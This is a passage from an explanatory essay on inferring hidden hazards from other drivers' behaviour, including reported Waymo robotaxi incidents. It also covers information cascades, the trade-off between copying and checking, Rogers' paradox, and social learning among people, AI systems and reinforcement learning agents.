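### From crossings to crowds and end-to-end models

These papers established the basic approach, which later work has applied beyond cars. Ranaraja (2024), in *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors*, adapts it for small robots moving through crowds, where a large neural network may be too slow. When a person turns suddenly, a simple formula places possible obstacles in front of them and on either side. The robot discards any that its lidar contradicts, combines nearby ones inferred from different people, and lets old ones fade so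 that it doesn't freeze in place.

Ranaraja notes that the formula also responds when people turn because they have changed their minds. In tests with 80 simulated layouts, at most about 12% of predictions at any distance were more than 40 centimetres from the nearest person or obstacle. But the simulated people steered by reacting to their surroundings, so they made fewer misleading turns than a real crowd would.

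It can be harder to tell whether an end-to-end driving model treats other cars' behaviour as evidence. Such a model is a neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path, often by imitating human drivers. People slow down when the car beside them brakes for no visible reason, so a model that imitates them could learn to do the same without anyone programming it. It could also learn to respond only to cars that are in its way. An engineer can look up the probability that Sun and colleagues' planner gave to a hidden pedestrian, but an end-to-end model may not contain such a number. Its developers would then have to test which response it had learned, for example by showing it the same scene with and without the neighbouring car braking.

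### Where the inference breaks down

All of these methods assume something about how drivers normally behave, and the driver in view may not behave that way. Distraction, for example, weakens the evidence from not braking more than the evidence from braking. Suppose one driver in five is looking at a phone and brakes 5% of the time whether or not there is a pedestrian. Braking is still strong evidence, raising the chance of a pedestrian from 2% to 23%, compared with 27% if every driver were attentive. But not braking lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. If the car's model treated every driver as attentive, its estimate would be 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of nearly three.

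Letting other drivers' caution slow a car down is therefore much safer than letting their confidence speed it up. Sun and colleagues simulate both uses, with a human driver who always sees the crossing and responds to it.

Local habits can change what a manoeuvre means. In one of Sun and colleagues' illustrations, a self-driving car waiting at a red light to turn right sees cars in a left-turn lane set off. It infers that they have a green arrow, so the traffic it would otherwise have to give way to must be stopping. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention Pittsburgh's customs about who goes first in left turns. Drivers there often let the first car turn left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes. A self-driving car that made the same inference in Pittsburgh could pull out in front of traffic that has a green light.

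The other driver may also be reacting to the self-driving car. If the car signals that it wants to change lanes, its neighbour may brake to let it in. Suppose this raises the chance of braking at an empty crossing from 5% to 40%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2.25, and the same brake lights now raise the probability of a pedestrian only to about 4%. Afolabi and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, because the observing car is behind the other one in their setting. Sun and colleagues model drivers as responding to the self-driving car's movements, but assume that all those drivers are human. If two self-driving cars both used the method, each could slow down because the other had, even if the road ahead of both was clear.

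### The Waymo incidents of November 2026

In November 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, mishandled two kinds of situation in which the surrounding traffic might have helped them.

In a traffic break, police cars slow or stop all the lanes of a freeway so that crews can work on the road ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that on 6 November the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while it cleared debris. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped cars and looked for a way round them. A video from the front row shows it edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other traffic. An earlier report, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), dates the incident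 to 10 November, the day a television station shared the video.

Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. He was confused the first time he encountered one, but he saw police cars swerving across the road with their lights on and stayed behind them. He argues that any other driver would have done the same, and that driving is partly a social activity that written rules don't fully cover.

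The other situation was a closed lane. The recall notice, as reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. It also lists three more Waymo cars that, a few days later, entered lanes marked with cones as closed for construction.

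Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways. The department called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

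The incidents don't establish that the software ignored the other drivers. It may have classified the stopped cars on Interstate 280 as ordinary congestion, which a driver can sensibly try to get round. It may have detected that something was wrong but given that too little weight. It may also have recognised the police cars without having a suitable response to them. The robotaxi's hesitation at the gap is consistent with all three explanations.

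An earlier recall shows why the distinction matters. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives two possible causes. The cars might fail to recognise the construction zone, or they might enter it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If those hazards included other vehicles, a car could have entered a closed lane to avoid hitting them. It would have predicted where the other drivers were going without treating their absence from the empty lane as evidence that it was closed.

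A traffic break also shows a limit of the methods that fill in an occupancy grid. They infer whether something is in a hidden space, but the road just beyond the patrol cars may be both visible and empty. Itkina and colleagues use other drivers' behaviour only where the car's own sensors can't see, so their system would discard what the stopped traffic implied about that stretch of road. The car needs to infer that nobody is allowed to drive there, which is more like inferring a red light than a hidden pedestrian. Parr and colleagues' approach comes closer because it infers a signal from how drivers respond to it, but their model has no signal for a police order.

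We would need Waymo's own account of what its cars detected, and how the planner used it, to know which cues they missed. Waymo could test the role of other drivers by replaying a closed-lane incident in simulation and adding a car driving in the closed lane, far enough ahead not to be an obstacle. If the robotaxi became more willing to enter the lane, the software must have been treating other drivers' use of a lane as evidence that it was open. If nothing changed, the software probably wasn't treating the absence of cars as evidence that the lane was closed either.

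## How sensible copying can lock a group into an error

In the braking example, the second car adds no evidence because its driver is only reacting to the first. The same can be true of nearly everyone in a large group. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that agents who all reason correctly can settle on the wrong choice and stay there, even when their combined information is more than enough to identify the right one.

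### The model, agent by agent

Suppose a company's AI agents decide one after another whether to adopt a new software package, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right answer with probability p, here 2/3, and errors in different agents' tests are independent. Each agent sees what all the earlier ones chose, but not their test results. Every agent wants to adopt a sound package and reject a faulty one. If an agent concludes that the package is equally likely to be sound or faulty, it tosses a coin.

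The first agent has only its own test result, so it adopts the package if the test passes and rejects it if the test fails. Every later agent can therefore infer that result from the first agent's choice.

Suppose the first agent adopts. If the second agent's test also passes, it adopts too. If its test fails, the two results cancel out and the agent tosses a coin. A second adoption is therefore weaker evidence than the first, because it may come from a failed test and a coin toss.

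The third agent sees two adoptions. The first has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), which is 2. After seeing the first agent adopt, the second adopts a sound package with probability (1 + p)/2, or 5/6, and a faulty one with probability (2 − p)/2, or 4/6, so its adoption has a likelihood ratio of 5/4. Together, the two adoptions raise the odds that the package is sound from even to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

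If the third agent's own test fails, the odds halve to 1.25 to 1. The package is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so the agent adopts it, just as it would if the test had passed. This holds for any p between 1/2 and 1, because the first adoption exactly cancels the failed test and the second shifts the odds in favour of the package being sound.

The third agent is now in an information cascade. It would have adopted the package whatever its test result, so its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the fourth agent no evidence. The fourth agent therefore has the same evidence as the third and makes the same choice, as does every agent after it. The odds are still 2.5 to 1 after a thousand adoptions. Two rejections at the start would likewise lock the group into rejecting the package. If the first two agents choose differently, the third infers that one test passed and one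 failed, and the process starts again.

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), which simulates social learning with language models as the agents, gives a compact version of the rule. If each agent's own signal is correct with probability p, that signal affects its choice only while the public belief is between 1 − p and p. The public belief is the probability that adopting is the right choice, as an outsider would infer it from the choices so far. In the example, two adoptions raise the public belief to 71%, just above the 67% accuracy of a single test, so the next agent adopts whatever its own test shows.

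### How often the group ends up wrong

Suppose the package is sound. The first test passes with probability p, and the second agent then also adopts with probability (1 + p)/2, which puts the group in the correct cascade after two agents. The first test fails with probability 1 − p, and the second agent then also rejects with probability (2 − p)/2, which puts the group in the wrong cascade. The probabilities are the same for a faulty package, with adoption and rejection swapped.

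| | After two agents | With p = 2/3 | Final outcome with p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cascade | p(p + 1)/2 | 5/9 | 5/7 |
| Wrong cascade | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 2/9 | 2/7 |
| No cascade yet | p(1 − p) | 2/9 | 0 |

If a pair of agents doesn't start a cascade, the next pair is in the same position as the first, so the final probabilities of a correct and an incorrect cascade keep the ratio of 5 to 2. A cascade starts quickly. With p at 2/3, fewer than three agents choose, on average, before one begins, and the chance that none has begun after ten agents is about 0.05%.

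The group therefore ends up wrong 29% of the time, compared with 33% for one agent that relies on its own test. A large group that pooled its test results would almost never be wrong. Even three agents that shared their results and followed the majority would be wrong only 26% of the time, which is better than a thousand agents that shared only their choices.

More accurate signals help, but the loss remains large. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues compares how much accuracy agents gain by watching others' choices with how much they would gain by seeing everyone's signals. In this model, watching choices gives them less than half of the possible gain, however accurate the signals are. When p is 2/3, it gives them a seventh.

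The coin toss causes some of this loss. If undecided agents followed their own tests instead, two adoptions would always mean two passed tests. The probability of a wrong cascade would then be (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 20% when p is 2/3.

Banerjee published a related model in the same year and introduced it with a more extreme case. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private signal, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first's, which leaves the original 51%, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as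 does everyone after them, and all hundred end up at A.

If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known of one signal for A and two for B, including her own, and she and everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for this effect, in which the second person's choice is sensible for her but deprives everyone behind her of information.

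The order of the evidence also matters. In the software example, everyone adopts the package if two passed tests come before two failed ones, and rejects it if the order is reversed. Repeated runs of the same process can therefore end differently. When researchers set up several separate copies of an online music market, the songs' popularity rankings hardly matched.

A group can be wrong more often when its first agent is slightly better informed than the others. If the first agent's test is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second agent always defers to the first, and so does everyone later. The group is then wrong 32% of the time instead of 29%. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their survey as a way to limit this kind of influence.

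Charging agents for their tests has a similar effect. If a test costs anything, the second agent has no reason to run one, because even a result that disagreed with the first agent's choice would only leave the second agent undecided. Later agents have no reason to test either, so the whole group relies on one test and is wrong a third of the time.

### When some agents have very strong evidence

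The group gets stuck because the strength of each agent's own evidence is limited. In the example, no test result has a likelihood ratio above 2, so none can outweigh public odds of 2.5 to 1. Economists call such signals bounded. Signals are unbounded if an agent always has some chance of receiving evidence stronger than any given limit, in either direction. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that a group whose members want the same thing is certain to learn the truth eventually if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong choice if they are bounded.

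Suppose one agent in a hundred reads the package's source code, which always reveals whether it is sound. If the group has started adopting a faulty package, each new agent has a 1% chance of discovering the fault. An agent that discovers it rejects the package, and the others can tell why, because at that stage no agent would reject it for any other reason. Further adoptions also become informative. A hundred agents in a row would all adopt a faulty package only 37% of the time, so a hundred consecutive adoptions have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of the package being sound.

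Smith and Sørensen's result concerns what happens eventually, which may be too late to be useful. If only one agent in ten thousand read the code, a wrong run of adoptions would survive the next thousand agents 90% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could show whether very strong signals are extremely rare or do not exist. In a group of limited size, the important question is how often somebody finds strong evidence.

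A group can also settle on an error without a cascade in the strict sense. If signals vary in strength up to some maximum, each agent may still have a small chance of going against the majority, but that chance can shrink so fast that, from some point on, no agent does.

Smith and Sørensen found that another outcome is possible when agents want different things. Beliefs can settle at a point where nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices, and agents with the same goals keep splitting between two options. Members of a group can therefore go on disagreeing even after they have stopped learning from one another.

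### Why a cascade is easy to break

Because a cascade does not gain evidence as it grows, a small amount of public information can break it. Suppose that after a thousand adoptions somebody publishes a test that the package failed, and this test is as accurate as the agents' own. The odds fall from 2.5 to 1 to 1.25 to 1. An agent whose own test also fails will now reject the package, while an agent whose test passes will adopt it. The agents' choices depend on their tests again, so later agents can learn from those choices. Even a published test that was right only 60% of the time would be enough.

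The group may still return to its earlier choice, but repeated public information makes it increasingly likely to end up right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that, when signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth agent has a 0.81 probability of being in a correct cascade if no signals are published. Publishing an average of one signal per thousand agents raises this probability to 0.86, and publishing ten raises it to 0.98.

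Publishing information too early can do harm. Suppose that, before the first agent chooses, somebody publishes the result of a test that is right 68% of the time. Every agent then follows the published result whatever its own test shows, so the group is wrong 32% of the time. The same result published during a cascade would improve later agents' choices without hiding any information, because those choices already revealed nothing about the agents' own tests.

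The possibility that the facts have changed can also break a cascade. Suppose the developers may have released a new version of the package, and a new version is as likely to be faulty as sound. Once the probability of a new release exceeds about 22%, the public belief falls below 67% and agents go by their own tests again, even if the package has not changed. With more accurate signals, a smaller probability is enough. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, who call such swings fads, the right choice has a 5% chance of having changed, but the group's choice has a more than 9% chance of changing.

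Groups that agree for other reasons are not fragile in this way. If members punish dissent or benefit from matching one another, each new member increases what the others would lose by leaving the majority.

It can be hard to tell whether a real reversal was a broken cascade. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues offers a New Mexico village as a possible example. The share of its 84 maize growers who planted a new hybrid rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This fits a broken cascade, but the villagers had by then eaten the maize, which gave them much stronger evidence than the small public signal the model needs to break a cascade.

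### Finer choices and visible reasons

An agent's choice to adopt or reject doesn't show how confident it was. Suppose each agent in the software example had to state a probability instead. The first would say 67% or 33%, depending on its test, and the second would say 80%, 50% or 20%. Each later agent could work out every earlier test result from how the stated probabilities changed, so no cascade would form and the group would approach certainty.

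This works only if any change in an agent's belief, however small, changes what it does. If the scale stopped at 75%, every agent with a higher probability would give the same answer, and a cascade could form there. Banerjee's main model has a cascade even though agents choose from a continuous range of options. Only one option has any payoff, and an option close to it is worth no more than one far from it, so an agent either copies a predecessor's exact choice or ignores it.

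When agents choose from a limited number of options, adding more usually makes them less likely to settle on a wrong one. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) gives a limit on how often agents who reason correctly can settle on a wrong extreme option. Suppose the strongest signal against that option would, on its own, make an agent 95% sure that the option was wrong. With two options, the group wrongly settles on it at most about 5% of the time, and with four evenly spaced options, at most about 1% of the time. The limit is lower with four options because agents need to be much more confident before the strongest contrary signal stops affecting their choice. But an added option can also do harm, since agents may settle too early on an attractive compromise, as the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues notes. In the software example, that compromise might be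 a trial installation.

Visible reasons help in the same way as finer choices. If the agents could see all the earlier test results, they would eventually choose correctly, even if they started badly. Seeing only some of the reasons may not be enough, because people often leave reasons out, especially those they got from someone else, and the survey shows that wrong cascades can then still form and last forever. They can also form if learning a predecessor's reasons takes a little effort, because at some point copying the choice becomes better than making that effort.

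A group can stay locked into an error even when agents see how earlier choices turned out. Suppose that package A either saves or wastes one hour a week, and package B either saves or wastes two. If the early evidence favours A and counts against B, the first agents adopt A. Everybody can see that it saves them an hour, so later agents adopt it too. As with the avoided lane, nobody ever tries B, which might have saved two hours.

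### Counting every follower as a separate source

So far, every agent has understood that its predecessors were copying. Eyster and Rabin study naive inference, in which an agent overlooks the copying and treats each predecessor's choice as if it came only from that predecessor's private signal. If a hundred diners have gone one after another into the same restaurant, a diner who reasons correctly infers no more than two signals in the restaurant's favour, but a naive diner infers a hundred.

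In the software example, naive agents would make the same choices as agents who reason correctly, but they would be far more confident. After ten adoptions, the correct odds that the package is sound are 2.5 to 1. A naive agent doubles the odds for each adoption and gets 1,024 to 1. One published test failure would only halve those odds, which wouldn't change the agent's choice. A naive group's error is therefore much harder to correct, and it gets harder with each new adoption.

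Naive inference can also mislead a group that would otherwise have learned the truth. Suppose that each agent states its exact odds, and call the likelihood ratios of the first three agents' signals L1, L2 and L3. Starting from even odds, the first agent states L1, and the second multiplies this by its own ratio and states L1 × L2. An agent who reasons correctly in third place would need only the second agent's statement and its own signal:

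L1 × L2 × L3

A naive agent in third place multiplies both earlier statements by its own ratio:

L1 × (L1 × L2) × L3 = L1² × L2 × L3

The third agent counts the first signal twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, the later evidence may never outweigh them.

Eyster and Rabin simulated this with signals of every strength, including arbitrarily strong ones, and recorded how often an agent was at least 95% sure of the wrong answer.

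| Agent's place in the sequence | Correct reasoning | Naive inference |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Third | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Fifth | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Tenth | 0.2% | 11.2% |

In about 11% of runs, the naive group became completely confident in a false conclusion. The correct reasoners eventually learned the truth, as Smith and Sørensen's result implies for signals of this kind.

Agents who used Bayes' rule correctly could not be confidently wrong this often. If two possibilities are equally likely at the start, an agent who reasons correctly becomes 99% sure of the false one at most once in 99 cases. Agents in an ordinary cascade may often be wrong, but they are unsure. If a group is both confident and often wrong, its members are miscounting their evidence or making a false assumption about its source.

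Naive agents may even be better off not watching others. In another version of the model, three agents take turns indefinitely and get a new private signal each time. Each could learn the truth from its own signals alone, but when they watch one another, all three can become certain of the wrong answer.

Reasoning correctly is hard, however. When each agent states its exact odds, an agent who reasons correctly uses only the latest statement, which already includes all the earlier signals. In most other situations, it has to work out which agents saw which others. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people who see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant or drug to discount fully for the neighbours' influence on one another.

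Discounting other agents' choices as heavily as possible is also unsafe. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Bohren in which some agents watch their predecessors and others decide alone, and nobody can tell which are which. If the watchers' estimate of how many others are watching is roughly right, they eventually learn the truth. If the estimate is much too low, they can become certain of something false. If it is much too high, they dismiss even a long run of matching choices as copying, so a few dissenters can change their minds and they never settle on a belief.

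### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes a version with an urn that is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. Students come up one at a time, draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess about the majority colour. A drawn marble matches the majority colour two thirds of the time, so it is as reliable as a test in the software example.

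Anderson and Holt paid participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses were strong enough evidence to outweigh a participant's own draw. This shows that people sometimes set aside their own evidence even when nobody is pressing them to conform. It doesn't show that they used Bayes' rule, because someone who just followed a clear majority of the earlier guesses would often have made the same choice.

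In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran an experiment to find out why people joined cascades. They found little evidence that participants used Bayesian reasoning. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better.

Longer sequences fit the model even less well. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found that cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed, and that when the group switched choices, it usually switched to the correct one. They explain this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake makes little difference to their expected payoff. Someone whose private signal disagrees with the majority has less to lose by departing from it, and so is more likely to do so. Each choice, whether it follows the majority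 or departs from it, is therefore evidence about that person's signal, so the group keeps learning.

Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of such experiments found that people follow others too rarely when their own signal disagrees. This makes them less accurate but gives information to everyone who chooses after them. In the software example, if the first eleven agents all followed their own tests, each would be wrong a third of the time. The twelfth could count their choices as eleven separate test results, add its own, and be wrong only 12% of the time.

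Eyster and Rabin argue that people's reluctance to follow others is compatible with naive inference, which makes agents trust a crowd too much. A person can give other people's choices too little weight compared with her own signal, and still give the earliest choices far too much weight compared with later ones. They consider the second error more important in the long run because it determines whether a group can recover from a bad start. An experiment that measures only how often people abandon their own signal could fail to detect the second error.

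This evidence is a reason not to assume that AI agents that reason better individually will be more accurate as a group. If software that applied Bayes' rule perfectly replaced the people in the marble game, it would make better use of the guesses it saw. But it would lack the stubbornness and mistakes that kept people's choices informative, so after a few turns its own guesses would reveal nothing new.

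## When to copy and when to check

A player in the marble game gets only one draw. Outside the laboratory, an agent can often find out more before it acts, though this takes time or effort. It can read a package's source code, ask for a supplier's accounts, or slow down and look at the lane. So it has to decide whether to copy the others or check for itself.

If a check would reveal any error in time to avoid it, the agent should check when:

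probability that copying is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose an AI agent is about to install the software package that every other agent on the project uses. It estimates a 1% chance that the package is faulty. A faulty package would cost $100, and reading the source code would cost $2. Checking would save $1 on average but cost $2, so the agent should copy the others and install it. If the chance of a fault were above 2%, the agent should check first.

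The probability in this rule is the agent's estimate after weighing the social evidence, so an agent that overcounts that evidence will check too rarely. After ten adoptions in the cascade example, the chance that the package is faulty is still about 29%, and a check that cost 2 would save about 29 on average. A naive agent, which counts every adoption as a separate test, puts the chance at 0.1% and expects the check to save only 0.1.

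A check is also useless if no result could change what the agent does, as with one more ordinary test in that cascade. The agent should either do a check that could change its mind, such as reading the source code, or not check at all.

### Who gains from a check

Now suppose that 20 other agents will install whatever the first one installs. The chance of a fault is again 1%, so a check by the first agent saves each of the 21 agents 1 on average, or 21 in total. The first agent still gains only 1 of that and gives up 2 to check. An agent that considers only its own payoff will copy, although the check would leave the 21 agents better off by 19 overall.

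Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The first agent has reason to check only if the chance of a fault is above 2%, but the group gains from a check if the chance is above about 0.1%. If the chance is between those two figures, an agent can follow the rule correctly and still leave the group worse off.

The group needs only one check, however. If all 21 agents read the source code, they spend 42 to save 21, so each agent has reason to hope that another will check. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the same free-rider problem in economic models where players can see the results of other people's experiments. The players try fewer unfamiliar options than would be best for the group. Evidence on whether people do this is mixed, though several experiments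 found that they explore less in groups.

### Rogers' paradox

Over time, agents may switch to whichever of copying and checking serves them better. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models this with an invented species, the snerdwump, to test arguments about whether natural selection limits human culture. Snerdwumps live in a changing environment. Some spend effort finding out what behaviour suits it now, and the rest copy a member of the previous generation. Whichever kind does better becomes more common.

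When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has just checked, so they get recent information without checking for themselves. Once copiers are common, they mostly copy each other, and their information may be many generations old. Checkers do equally well whatever others do. Copying therefore spreads until copiers do no better than checkers, and at that point the population does only as well on average as it did before there were any copiers. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

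An online tutorial, *Model 18*, simulates a version of the model. The right behaviour is worth 1. A checker pays 0.2 and finds the right behaviour half the time, so it averages 0.3. A copier pays nothing, but there is a 10% chance in each generation that the environment has changed and everything it could copy is wrong. The tutorial's equations give these long-run averages:

| Copiers in the population | Agents that are right | Checker's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
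|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 56% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 83% | 33% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The group does best when 56% of agents copy. Copiers still earn more than checkers at that point, so copying keeps spreading until it reaches 83%. The group then does only as well as if everyone had checked, because the money saved on checks exactly offsets the loss from fewer agents being right.

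Making copying easier or more accurate cannot raise this population's average payoff in the long run, because the average always returns to a checker's payoff. The average does rise when checking becomes easier. For example, it goes from 0.3 to 0.4 if each check subtracts 0.1 from the checker's payoff instead of 0.2.

The paradox disappears if the environment never changes, because old information is then as useful as new information. Rogers concluded that if culture does benefit people on average, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

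### Copying first and checking when it fails

The model leaves out agents that can both copy and check. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a critical learner, which copies first and checks for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. With the tutorial's numbers, a population of critical learners is right 91% of the time and checks only 18% of the time. Its average payoff is 0.87, nearly three times that of checkers.

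Critical learners largely avoid the free-rider problem because each one checks for its own benefit when copying has failed it, and others can then copy what it finds. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learners always do better than pure copiers and usually better than pure checkers. Once critical learners are common, other strategies can't displace them unless copying is very inaccurate, copying takes much more effort than checking, or the environment changes very fast.

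This solution assumes that an agent can tell, without effort and before any harm is done, that what it copied doesn't work. That is reasonable for a package that fails to install, but not for one that corrupts one file in a thousand, which a critical learner would go on using just as a pure copier would. The solution also doesn't help with the avoided lane, where a copier never discovers its mistake. When mistakes do serious harm or are hard to notice, the agent has to decide whether to check before it copies, and the externality returns.

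### The social learning tournament

In Rogers' model, copiers choose someone at random, whose behaviour is either right or wrong. Copying can work much better when the agents being copied have several options and use the best one they know. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) measured how much better by running a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. It drew 104 entries, each a strategy for deciding when to copy.

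The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours. Most paid little, a few paid very well, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent didn't yet know.
- Observe revealed, with some error, what another agent was doing and how well it paid.
- Exploit used a behaviour that the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

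Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score depended on its share of the population over the last quarter of the simulation. Entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

Innovate and Observe each took one round, so copying was no faster than finding things out independently. Even so, entries that learned mainly by copying tended to do best. The winner, discountmachine, entered by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, hardly ever used Innovate. When the organisers altered it to learn only by Innovate, it came last among the finalists.

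Copying did well because agents usually displayed their best option. Innovate returned a random behaviour, with an average payoff, but an agent using Exploit had normally picked the best of those it knew. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the best of five random behaviours has about 2.3 times the average payoff. This advantage was large enough for copying to succeed even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new. Copying performed poorly when Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from others' choices.

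The investors studied by Barron and colleagues were misled by selection because they used a record of screened projects to judge new, unscreened ones. A copier in the tournament benefits from selection because it adopts the same behaviour that the other agent selected.

The winner also gave less weight to old information. It estimated the present payoff of a behaviour as:

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i)

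Here w is the payoff the agent remembers, i is the number of rounds since the agent learned that payoff, p is the estimated chance per round that the payoff has changed, and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 when the agent saw it 20 rounds ago, the average is 2, and p is 5%. The payoff has only a 36% chance of being unchanged, so the estimate is about 4.9. The result of an agent's own check goes out of date in the same way.

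The strategies that won were bad for the populations they took over. When Rendell and colleagues ran each finalist in a population by itself, the agents using higher-ranked strategies tended to earn less. The heaviest copiers relied on discoveries that other strategies made. Without those strategies, they got new behaviours mainly through their own copying errors, which sometimes gave them a random behaviour. Once the organisers removed those errors, populations of pure copiers could no longer keep their earnings up. But discountmachine still came first against other strategies without the errors, so it didn't need to innovate to win.

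### Learning from an AI that learned from everyone

People who ask a language model for an answer are copying a system that learned from what people wrote. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds such a system to Rogers' model. The simulated people can learn for themselves, which takes effort and often fails, or ask the AI, which takes none. The AI is right as often as the population was, on average, in the previous step of the simulation.

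The population ended up no better informed than it would have been without the AI, even when copying the AI was easier or more reliable than copying another person. This matches Rogers' result, except that people copied one very popular source instead of many random ones.

Collins and colleagues then compared two ways of being careful. In the first, people could use the AI only when they could expect it to do better than they would alone. They relied on it much less, but the population's average stayed the same. In the second, called critical learning, people looked at the AI's answer and worked the problem out themselves if it was wrong. This raised the average, though by less when the world changed quickly. It again assumes that people recognise a wrong answer, but Collins and colleagues cite research in which people took a model's wrong answers to be correct.

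In another version, the AI could investigate the world for itself, as current agents do when they run code. When investigating took little effort, the whole population benefited if the AI usually succeeded. If it usually failed, it spread its mistakes, and the population did worse unless people checked its answers.

Copying may also make people worse at checking. In a further simulation, each time people learned from the AI, their chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so seven consultations more than halved it. When the AI was the only source people could copy, the population did worse than critical learners who kept their skills. When people could also copy one another, with a larger penalty, they gradually relied less on the AI and average performance stayed high. These simulations rest on a few simple assumptions and don't estimate how much skill real users lose.

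### Agents that learn to follow experts

In all these models, the researchers gave agents the ability to copy. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) examined whether agents would discover copying on their own. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They had to visit three identical goal tiles on a grid in a hidden order, and received a reward of 1 for each correct visit and a penalty of 1.5 for each wrong one. They shared the grid with experts that were good at working out the order.

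Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned nothing from the experts. They visited one tile, collected the reward that the first tile always gave, and stopped. Such agents change their behaviour only in response to rewards, and they received none for watching an expert succeed. The researchers then gave the agents a second task, predicting what they would see next. To predict well, an agent had to learn how the experts moved, and many of these agents then followed them.

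Most of the agents scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the order was clear. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong visits, agents didn't learn to rely on the experts. This fits the copy-or-check rule, because agents could then find the order themselves without being penalised for mistakes.

Agents that always trained with experts came to depend on them. When left alone, they stopped exploring and their scores fell, even though they had been able to solve the task alone earlier in training. Ndousse and colleagues corrected this in one agent by switching it to 75% solo and 25% shared practice. The agent could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

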